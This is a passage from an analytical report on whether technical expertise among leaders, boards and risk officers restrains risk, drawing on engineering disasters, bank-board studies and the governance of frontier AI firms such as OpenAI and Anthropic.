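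Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of launch is a good argument for writing such rules early. If NASA had already set a minimum temperature for the rings, Thiokol's engineers wouldn't have had to defend one that night. An AI firm's testers would face the same objection if they proposed a new limit days before a model's release. A safety framework can spare them that argument, but only if leaders don't waive it as readily as Mulloy waived his restriction.

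### The 737 MAX

Dennis Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer who had spent his career at Boeing, was chief executive when the 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Some people at Boeing had worried about MCAS before the crashes, and the company either dismissed their concerns or didn't deal with them adequately, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the congressional investigation. It is less clear how far up the company these concerns went. But the first crash was also a warning, and the chief executive, the board and the regulator all knew about it. The MAX continued to fly until the second crash, less than five months later.

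Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, which had already launched a more efficient rival. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that, according to the investigation, everyone working on the MAX could see the schedule pressure. Boeing withheld crucial information from its customers and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots.

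House Transportation Committee investigators blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan.

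The engineers' mistakes and management's secrecy need different remedies. A chief executive with the right knowledge might have questioned the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds, but an aerospace engineering degree doesn't make someone an expert in how pilots react to confusing alarms. Understanding the software better wouldn't have made anyone more honest about MCAS, because withholding information about it wasn't a technical mistake.

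The board of directors seems to have done little to make up for this. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed most of the case to go ahead. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board set up no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The two sides settled two months later, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

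### A more expert board

The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and changed how its board worked, according to Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The company created a board committee for aerospace safety, separated the roles of chief executive and chair, and promised to have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety. Everyone on the new committee had extensive experience in such fields. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

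Another accident happened anyway in January 2024, when a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place, and nobody put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and the workers did not record the removal or have an inspector check the plug.

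The board had received separate reports on most of these problems: defects from Spirit, the amount of repair work, poor record-keeping and the loss of experienced staff after the pandemic layoffs. The accident involved all four. The shortage of experienced staff also fits Zhang and colleagues' argument for steady hiring. A director who had worked as an engineer would have understood each report but still couldn't have known that one particular aircraft was missing four bolts.

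Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring their duties. Zurn found that the board had been attentive to safety and that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the accident. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), who were among Boeing's lawyers, note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is".

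The reforms affected how quickly Boeing's board reacted to the blowout. The safety committee met within a day and twice more within a week, and some of its members planned to visit the factory. Neither the ruling nor the accident shows whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer, because directors can try sincerely and fail, and nobody knows how many accidents Boeing would have had without the reforms.

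The FAA, an outside regulator, imposed the firmest limit on production. Within three weeks it had barred Boeing from increasing MAX production, which effectively capped output at 38 a month. It then listed 97 alleged violations by Boeing and Spirit. Boeing agreed to buy Spirit, partly to improve quality. In May 2025 Boeing reached an agreement with the Department of Justice that let it avoid prosecution but required it to pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

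### Did Boeing decline because finance people replaced engineers?

Many people blame Boeing's troubles on its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. They say that executives who cared about costs and the share price pushed aside the engineers who had made the company great.

Some good evidence supports the story. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a section on how the merger changed the company's culture. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners. It launched the MAX in 2011 under James McNerney, who had an MBA and no engineering degree, so Muilenburg inherited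 the project.

But the story fits the leaders' own training rather badly:

| Chief executive | Training | In office | Notable events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Shrontz | Law and business | 1986–1996 | Development of the 777 |
| Philip Condit | Engineering | 1996–2003 | Merger; move to Chicago |
| Harry Stonecipher | Physics | 2003–2005 | Continued change of culture |
| James McNerney | Business | 2005–2015 | Launch of the MAX |
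| Dennis Muilenburg | Aerospace engineering | 2015–2019 | MAX enters service; both crashes |
| David Calhoun | Accounting | 2020–2024 | Board reforms; door plug blowout |
| Kelly Ortberg | Mechanical engineering | From 2024 | Agreement with the Department of Justice |

William Allen, who led Boeing into the jet age, was a lawyer. The company later developed the 777, which many engineers consider one of its best aircraft, under another lawyer, who also had an MBA. The chief executive who agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters was an engineer, and Stonecipher had trained in physics. An engineer was also in charge during the crashes, and an accountant had taken over by the time the door plug blew off. Seven people are too few to reveal a pattern, and there isn't much sign of one here.

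A more plausible version of the claim is that Boeing's priorities changed, regardless of what its leaders had studied. If a company judges its chief executive by costs and deliveries, an engineer in the job will probably focus on them too. Mason's remark about hats applies to an engineer's whole career as well as to one evening. This version is harder to test because priorities are harder to document than degrees, and it is easy to infer bad priorities from bad results.

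### OceanGate

Stockton Rush, the founder and chief executive of OceanGate, had a degree in aerospace engineering. His company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible, Titan, whose hull was made largely of carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he gave Rush a written report of his concerns about the vessel, including the hull.

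The company was short of money, and independent certification would have taken both money and time. Rush went ahead without it and argued publicly that such checks held back innovation. In June 2023 Titan imploded, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The US Coast Guard concluded in August 2025 that the disaster was preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where staff feared losing their jobs if they raised concerns.

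Unlike the managers at Thiokol, Rush faced no pressure to overrule his staff for a customer, and he took the risk himself by getting into the submersible. He must have believed it was safe enough, so he most likely misjudged the danger.

This makes OceanGate the clearest of the three cases of a technical leader who trusted his own judgement too much. He had the capability expertise to build a vessel that reached the Titanic several times, and each successful dive could have strengthened his confidence without showing how much longer the hull would last. As founder and chief executive, he could also dismiss the person who disagreed with him, whereas Thiokol's engineers at least had NASA's promise not to launch against their company's advice.

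### Two safer organisations

Paul O'Neill was an economist and former government budget official when he became chief executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987. He surprised investors by telling them his first priority was worker safety. Managers had to report injuries to him quickly and explain how they would prevent more. By the time he left, the rate of injuries that kept people off work had fallen to a small fraction of its earlier level.

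O'Neill also dismissed a senior executive who hadn't told head office that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. Rush, by contrast, dismissed the man who brought him bad news. Neither decision required much technical knowledge, but employees at each company could easily tell from it whether they should speak up.

Alcoa's improvement under O'Neill is weaker evidence than it looks. We can't say how much of it was his doing, because we have no comparable company that he didn't run, and other companies were reducing injuries in those years too. Even someone who knew nothing about smelting could also learn a lot from a weekly count of burns and broken fingers, whereas the head of an AI firm may have no such count.

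Admiral Hyman Rickover, an electrical engineer, ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for about three decades, until 1982. The Navy reports that its ships have never had a reactor accident. That is not what the overconfidence theory would predict under a leader who knew the technology in detail and was famously sure of himself. Rickover used much of his expertise to find faults. He insisted on strict procedures and long training, interviewed candidates for officer posts himself, and had his own representatives report to him from shipyards and ships.

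Rickover also had unusual authority. In addition to his naval post, he had one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the safety of the reactors, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner couldn't easily overrule him. Mulloy and Lund had no comparable independence from the people waiting for a launch. Rickover's record may therefore owe as much to his position as to his training. It also concerns only the reactors. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with everyone aboard, although not because of a reactor accident.

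Of the five cases, Rickover's programme comes closest to what one would want from a technical leader at an AI firm, because he knew how reactors worked and paid close attention to how they could fail. But he was building a fairly stable technology for one customer. An AI firm that changes its models every few months would find it much harder to write detailed procedures and train people to follow them.

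### What a handful of cases can prove

The Challenger disaster shows that technical training does not guarantee that leaders will act on warnings. Alcoa shows that a company can become much safer under a leader without an engineering background. One case is enough to establish each of these points, whether or not it is typical.

The cases can't show how often technical training helps, because they are famous for ending in disaster. Imagine 200 engineering firms, 160 led by engineers and 40 led by other people. Over ten years, 8 of the firms led by engineers (5 percent) and 4 of the others (10 percent) have a disaster. The firms led by engineers have disasters half as often, but someone who studied only the 12 disasters would find an engineer in charge in two-thirds of them and might conclude that engineers are dangerous leaders.

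Engineers lead many engineering firms, so we should expect to find them in charge when such firms fail. Inquiries cover only the firms that had disasters. To learn whether engineers in charge make disasters more or less likely, we would also need to count the firms that had none.

The same problem affects how we judge the warnings. After an accident, investigators look for people who predicted it, and in a large organisation they can nearly always find some. They rarely look for warnings that no accident followed, which makes the leaders who ignored the correct one seem more foolish than they may have been. Shuttles flew safely several times after Thompson recommended in August 1985 that they stop. If Florida had been warmer when Challenger launched the following January, his memo might now look like routine caution.

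## Does expertise on the board restrain risk or encourage it?

Stockton Rush could dismiss the man who warned him about Titan's hull, but at most large companies the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. The board also chooses the chief executive, sets his or her pay, and can demand regular reports or form a committee to watch a particular danger, as Boeing's board did for aircraft safety. It rarely decides whether a particular product is ready. If staff asked for three more weeks of testing, the directors would probably hear about it only if the chief executive told them or they had already asked for reports on unfinished tests.

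Most directors of large companies are outsiders who have other work and learn about the company mainly from the managers they supervise, so managers can partly control what directors know. *Executive board composition and bank risk taking* (Berger, Kick and Schaeck, 2012) discusses Adams and Ferreira's argument that a chief executive shares less information with an independent board to keep it from interfering.

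Domain-expert directors, who made their careers in the firm's own industry, should be harder to mislead. CEIBS's *Experience Matters for Effectiveness of Independent Board Directors* describes a study that supports this. Companies manipulated their reported earnings less when independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee, and they overpaid their chief executives less often when more such directors sat on the compensation committee. Chief executives' jobs also depended more closely on results. These directors seem to serve shareholders well, but shareholders sometimes want more risk, so a better-informed board isn't necessarily more cautious.

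Most of the evidence on boards and risk comes from studies of banks, because there are thousands of them, they publish detailed accounts, and researchers can count the ones that fail.

### Financial experts on American bank boards

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many critics said that bank directors hadn't understood what their banks were buying. Citigroup responded to its losses by announcing plans to add directors with expertise in finance and investment, according to *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*.

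*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), reports that experts made up an average of 22 percent of a bank's independent directors in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008, and that about a quarter of the banks had none. Bank shares lost an average of 40 percent over 2007 and 2008. Shares lost about five percentage points more at banks where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher. After Minton and colleagues allowed for differences in lending and funding, this gap remained among the larger half of the banks but was no longer distinguishable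 from chance among all of them. Larger banks with more experts also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

Minton and colleagues suggest two explanations. Financial experts may be more comfortable with complicated products. They may also understand better than other directors that shareholders can profit from a gamble that earns nothing overall.

Suppose a bank has $100 million, of which $92 million belongs to depositors and $8 million to shareholders, and the government insures the deposits. The bank can make a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $20 million. If the bet wins, the shareholders gain $20 million. If it loses, they lose their $8 million and the government pays the other $12 million. The shareholders' average result is

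(1/2 × $20 million) − (1/2 × $8 million) = a gain of $6 million,

while the government loses an average of $6 million. A director who understands finance is more likely to notice this, and has a duty to the shareholders. An AI firm that would pay for only part of the harm its models caused would be in a similar position.

The study doesn't prove that the experts caused the risk-taking. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, but they accept that banks that wanted to take risks may have been more likely to appoint experts. They also defined experts broadly, including finance professors and the finance chiefs of ordinary companies. Only 12 percent of the experts were commercial bankers, and many of the experts may have known more about making money with financial products than about how banks fail.

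### Too many bankers

Almandoz and Tilcsik used a stricter definition in *When experts become liabilities* (2016), counting only directors whose main career had been in banking. They followed 1,307 local American banks from 1996 to 2012. Across all the banks, they found no clear relationship between the proportion of bankers on the board and the chance of failure, as they wrote in *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016). But among banks that faced a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher proportion of bankers on the board failed more often. The uncertainty came from growing fast, lending in unusual markets or competing hard with other local banks.

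Almandoz and Tilcsik also drew on interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, and they propose three reasons for the failures. First, experts get set in their ways, especially in groups. Second, they overrate their forecasts. IESE Business School's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) quotes one banker's boast that "every deal is doable; you just have to know how to structure it". Third, other directors defer to them. A chief executive whose board had only a few bankers said people spoke up freely because nobody worried about offending a colleague with massive experience.

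The link between bankers and failure remained when Almandoz and Tilcsik controlled for overall diversity, so it doesn't simply mean that diverse boards do better. A board of five bankers, three lawyers and two doctors is as diverse as one with two bankers, five lawyers and three doctors, but it has more than twice as many domain experts. Almandoz and Tilcsik also adjusted for the fact that some kinds of bank are more likely to appoint bankers. A bank planning to grow recklessly might still recruit bankers to help it do so, and the interviews can't show which of the three problems, if any, brought down a particular bank.

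The boards in the study had ten directors on average, and most had at least two banking experts. The study therefore mainly compares boards with some experts to boards with many, so it does not support having boards without bankers.

Frontier AI firms grow quickly, compete fiercely and sell products whose uses they can't fully foresee. These are roughly the conditions under which expert-heavy boards did badly. If the result carries over, a board made up mostly of AI researchers would be worrying. But Almandoz and Tilcsik counted failures of the banks themselves, and an AI firm could seriously harm other people while remaining profitable.

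### Too few experts

German banks provide the best-known evidence for the opposite view. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examines the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks. These boards appoint and monitor the managers, and German law separates them from the executive boards that run the banks. Hau and Thum checked the biographies of 593 supervisory board members against 14 criteria, six of them about financial experience. Members at private banks met an average of 1.51 of the six, compared with 0.39 at state-owned banks, largely because politicians and officials held many of the seats there.

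Between the start of 2007 and September 2008, state-owned banks lost about three times as much as private ones, relative to their size. For the 25 banks whose losses they could calculate, Hau and Thum estimate that losses as a share of assets were 46 percent smaller when the board had one standard deviation more financial experience. Education and management experience had no clear link with losses, so general competence doesn't seem to explain the result.

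A reckless chief executive might have arranged for a weak board, which would make the board's ignorance a result of the recklessness, not its cause. Hau and Thum therefore used only the part of the boards' financial experience that they could predict from state ownership and the number of political appointees, which a chief executive can't easily control, and the result held. But this test works only if state ownership affects losses solely through the board's competence, which is hard to believe. Before the crisis, the state-owned banks earned about €40,000 a year per employee and the private banks about €200,000. That gap could be due to chance, because profits varied so much, but Hau and Thum suggest that weak profits tempted banks to gamble. They blame poor supervision for the weak profits too, although a bank can be unprofitable for many other reasons.

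The study by Berger and colleagues, published by Germany's central bank, has a stronger design but measures something different. It covers the executives of 3,525 German banks between 1994 and 2010. Berger and colleagues looked only at changes that followed a retirement at the mandatory age, to avoid confusing the effect of a new executive with that of a new strategy. They measured risk as the ratio of a bank's risk-weighted assets to its total assets, which averaged about 60 percent. The weighting counts riskier assets for more, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond.

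Risk fell when a retirement led to a higher proportion of executives with doctorates, but by too little to matter in practice. Age mattered far more. A team about five years younger was associated with an increase in risk of 2.7 percentage points. The bank still chose each successor, so even this design doesn't fully remove the selection effect. A doctorate is also a poor measure of banking experience, and these executives ran the banks rather than supervising them.

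In a later review, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) list studies from countries including Spain, Italy, Ghana and China, and conclude that competent boards are associated with better bank performance. Most of these studies measured profit, and two that also looked at risk found mixed results. In China, directors' financial experience was associated with better performance, but their management experience with worse.

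Hau and colleagues concede that none of this is direct evidence of causation, but argue that a causal link is still plausible because it is unclear why successful banks would pay for competent directors who contributed nothing. One possible answer is that good directors prefer to join successful banks. The review also omits Minton and colleagues and Almandoz and Tilcsik, the two studies that fit its conclusion least well.

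The review opens with Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. Its directors had included the head of a drug company and a pioneer of self-driving cars, and few of them knew much about banking. This is only one case, but it suggests that a brilliant technologist may know little about the field in which a company's risks arise.

### Why the studies disagree

A board that judges risks well can still lose more money than one that judges them badly, if it takes more of them. Suppose a board of novices approves 10 risky investments and loses $4 million on each, while a board of experts approves 20 and loses $3 million on each. The experts choose better investments but lose $60 million, while the novices lose $40 million. If the experts had approved only 12, they would have lost $36 million and looked like the safer board. Studies of the risks banks chose can therefore have different results from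 studies of the losses they suffered.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Minton and colleagues found both more risk and worse results. Differences in who owned the banks may explain some of the rest. American shareholders stood to gain from risk, and expert directors could help them take it. Politicians on the boards of German state-owned banks had less to gain from risk, and may not have understood the American mortgage securities their banks were buying. If so, an expert would mostly have prevented mistakes.

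But two other studies don't fit this explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 German cooperative banks, whose owners are mostly their customers and have equal votes however much they invest. Banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and performed no better. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs, the largest professional group on these boards, were overconfident.

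Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas examined 572 listed American banks from 2001 to 2014 in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*. They found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors aimed to hold more capital, and rebuilt it faster when they fell short. This is almost the reverse of what Minton and colleagues found at large banks before the crisis. The effect was stronger when the experts personally had more to lose, because they worked at another financial firm or sat on several financial boards. It was also stronger where regulators watched the bank more closely.

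| Study | Experts | Banks | Result with more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | Independent directors from finance | US banks, 2003–2008 | More risk; worse results in the crisis |
| Almandoz and Tilcsik | Directors from banking | Local US banks, 1996–2012 | More failures, but only under uncertainty |
| Gilani and colleagues | Independent directors from finance | Listed US banks, 2001–2014 | More capital |
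| Hau and Thum | Supervisory board members with financial experience | Large German banks, 2007–2008 | Smaller losses |
| Froneberg and colleagues | Supervisory board members with financial expertise | German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | More risk |
| Berger and colleagues | Executives with doctorates | German banks, 1994–2010 | Very slightly less risk |

The most plausible reading is that expertise helps directors pursue the goals they already have. If they answer mainly to shareholders who profit from gambles, they will use it to find better gambles. If a failure would damage their own careers, or a regulator is likely to ask questions, they will use it to limit risk. The board's existing expertise probably matters too, since adding one banker to a board of politicians is very different from adding a sixth banker. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other on the same banks.

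### Boards outside banking

In other industries, researchers have mostly studied whether expert directors help firms innovate. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash found in *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards* (2012, journal version 2018) that companies with industry experts on their boards spent more on research and got more patents for the same spending. Their research spending was also associated with steadier later earnings, which suggests that the experts weren't just encouraging riskier projects. Sarto and Saggese studied privately held Italian high-tech companies and found that research spending was highest when boards had a moderate level of industry expertise. As in the banking evidence, some expertise seems to help, but a great deal may not.

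A study of medical products is more relevant to safety, although it looked at women on boards rather than experts. The study, described in Friedman's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, covered 4,271 recalls by 92 American companies between 2002 and 2013. When a defect was serious enough to threaten lives, companies with at least two women on the board announced the recall 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. That is 35 percent sooner, which implies a usual delay of about 52 days rather than 80. Having only one woman on the board made no difference to these recalls. For minor defects, where managers have more freedom to do nothing, companies with women on the board announced more than twice as many recalls.

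Companies that appoint more women may be more careful for other reasons, and the researchers say they don't yet know what explains the pattern. But their interviews at two companies show how a board can affect recall decisions it doesn't make, by setting expectations for the managers who make them. At one company, a committee of managers has three days to prove that a recall is unnecessary, or the recall goes ahead. At the other, the committee must prove that a recall is necessary, and has no deadline.

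Lund described the same difference when he said that Thiokol had to prove its rocket wouldn't work. A board can decide in advance who has to prove what, and it doesn't need engineers to do so. The directors of an AI firm could require staff to show that a model is safe enough before release, instead of making testers show that it is dangerous.

Many companies have tried to deal with new dangers by appointing a director who specialises in them. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) examines what large and small listed American companies disclosed about their boards in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The share that published a chart of their directors' skills rose from 14 to 66 percent. Over the same period, 143 companies in the S&P 500 began to list cybersecurity among those skills, and companies added hundreds of directors with narrow expertise in social, environmental or similar issues.

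Shapira and Nili see the appeal of appointing a specialist director, since even a well-meaning director may not know what to ask about a subject like cybersecurity. But they warn of authority bias, in which the other directors leave the subject to the specialist and stop thinking about it themselves. Almandoz and Tilcsik's interviewees described much the same deference to bankers. Deference could do more harm when the board has only one specialist, because no other director would be able to spot that person's mistakes. Shapira and Nili also warn of "board washing", when a company advertises a director's expertise to distract from how it behaves. An AI firm could do this by appointing a respected safety researcher to its board without changing anything else.

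### The standing of risk managers

Directors meet only occasionally, so much depends on the employees who look for risks every day. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how much influence these employees had at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. It measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had worked in banking.

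Banks that scored highly in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities when the crisis came and had fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 2000 to 2008. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk (how badly its shares did on the stock market's worst days) fell by 0.62 standard deviations the next year. Their 2013 published version covers 1995 to 2010 and also links higher scores to higher profits.

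Because this test compares each bank with itself, permanent differences in caution between banks can't explain the result. A bank could still become more cautious and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to adjust for this using each bank's earlier history, and the result held.

The index combines the risk officer's standing with the committee's expertise, so it can't show which matters more. But appointing a risk officer doesn't seem to be enough to reduce risk. Minton and colleagues found that banks with a chief risk officer were no less risky overall than banks without one. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and co-authors in which borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Pay is an imperfect measure of influence, but a bank that pays its risk manager far less than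 its head of trading will probably side with the head of trading when the two disagree.

The closest equivalent at an AI firm would be the head of safety. Outsiders could check whether that person ranks alongside the executives who build and sell the models, how often he or she reports to the board, and whether the job is filled at all. RMA's *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry* notes that one of the American banks that failed in the regional banking crisis had gone without a chief risk officer for an extended period beforehand.

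## Who leads the frontier AI firms, and who can stop a release?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were AI researchers before they ran large organisations. Amodei trained as a physicist, worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and was a lead author of a well-known 2016 paper on how AI systems can fail. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta left university to start companies. Both know software well, but neither has had a research career.

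| Firm | Leader | Training and research | Founder? | AI expertise on the board | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left a computer science degree; no research career | Yes | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, on the controlling foundation's board | Altman; the foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in physics; AI researcher | Yes | Amodei | Amodei; indirectly, the board and the trust that elects most of it |
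| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Doctorate in neuroscience; AI researcher | Yes | Sergey Brin, on the board of its parent, Alphabet | Google's executives; unclear who else |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Left university; no research career | Yes | Mostly executives and investors | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics; no AI research career | Yes | Mostly executives and investors | Musk |
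| Microsoft | Satya Nadella; Mustafa Suleyman runs its AI work | Nadella: engineering, computer science and business degrees. Suleyman: left a philosophy and theology degree | No, but Suleyman co-founded DeepMind | Nadella, who chairs it | Nadella and other executives |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Master's in engineering; co-author of DeepSeek papers | Yes | Not public | Probably Liang; Chinese regulators |
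| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | Computer science at Tsinghua University; co-author of AI papers | Yes | Zhang | No published rule; Chinese regulators |

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the unit's name is now SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Few of these firms' directors have done AI research, so Almandoz and Tilcsik's warning about boards full of industry experts hardly applies. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan does have useful experience from another field, since drug companies must test medicines before selling them.

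### OpenAI's two brakes

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone designated in his place makes the final decision, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If testers asked for three more weeks and the group recommended waiting, Altman could still release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI firms on their safety practices, recommends that OpenAI take this power away from its leaders.

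People outside management can also stop a release at OpenAI. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it and can appoint or remove every director. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

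Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a professor of machine learning known for finding ways to defeat models' safeguards. Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and has spent much of his career on AI safety. If safety expertise matters most in the people who can stop a release, it may be more useful on OpenAI's committee and foundation board than in its chief executive.

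But the committee, like most boards, depends on managers for much of its information. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors who serve on both not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board without a vote, so the prospect of profits should influence them less.

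The agreement could also change. One observer quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify it if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. Four of the board's six members made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to dismiss him.

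OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman but much less power over what happened next. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job and was willing to hire his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

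The board could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. An AI firm depends on a few hundred people whom any rival would hire, and on computing power that often comes from an investor. If both will go with the chief executive, the right to dismiss him gives the board little power.

Technical expertise didn't decide the outcome either. Sutskever was one of the world's most accomplished AI researchers, with a far stronger research record than Altman's. He voted to dismiss Altman, but within three days he had signed the employees' letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

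The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is an imperfect test of who can stop a release, because an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might accept a three-week delay with little protest, so a committee that can halt one model may have more practical power than a board that can only dismiss its leader. But a director who remembers 2023 may hesitate to confront Altman at all.

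### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic has a different outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said it created the trust because the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The trust can have up to five trustees, who own no shares in the company. When it began in 2023, it chose one of Anthropic's five directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now has the right to choose four of seven.

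The trustees are not mainly AI experts. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of America's central bank, had joined. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust can block company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), but its main power is to elect and remove directors. The new directors could then overrule or replace Amodei, though all of this would be hard to do before Thursday's release. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust also gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Kevin Frazier, a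 law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in Anthropic's filing that reserves the decision to release a dangerous model for the board.

The trust had a board majority only when its seats were filled. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the rules at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. He could therefore have won a vote that all of the trust's directors opposed, although the trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing a fourth director.

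Managers make the day-to-day decisions. In its first safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a physicist known for research on how models improve with size, took over the job from Sam McCandlish that year, AI Productivity reported.

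Kaplan and McCandlish both co-founded Anthropic. An officer with Kaplan's knowledge will understand a tester's argument, and as a co-founder he is hard to dismiss. But much of his reputation and wealth depends on the company, and he helped build what he judges. Admiral Rickover also held a post at a separate government agency, which gave him independence that a co-founder can't have.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust a larger role in checking this work. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers should make the trustees less dependent on what managers choose to tell them, but they don't include a veto.

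### What the stock market listing changed

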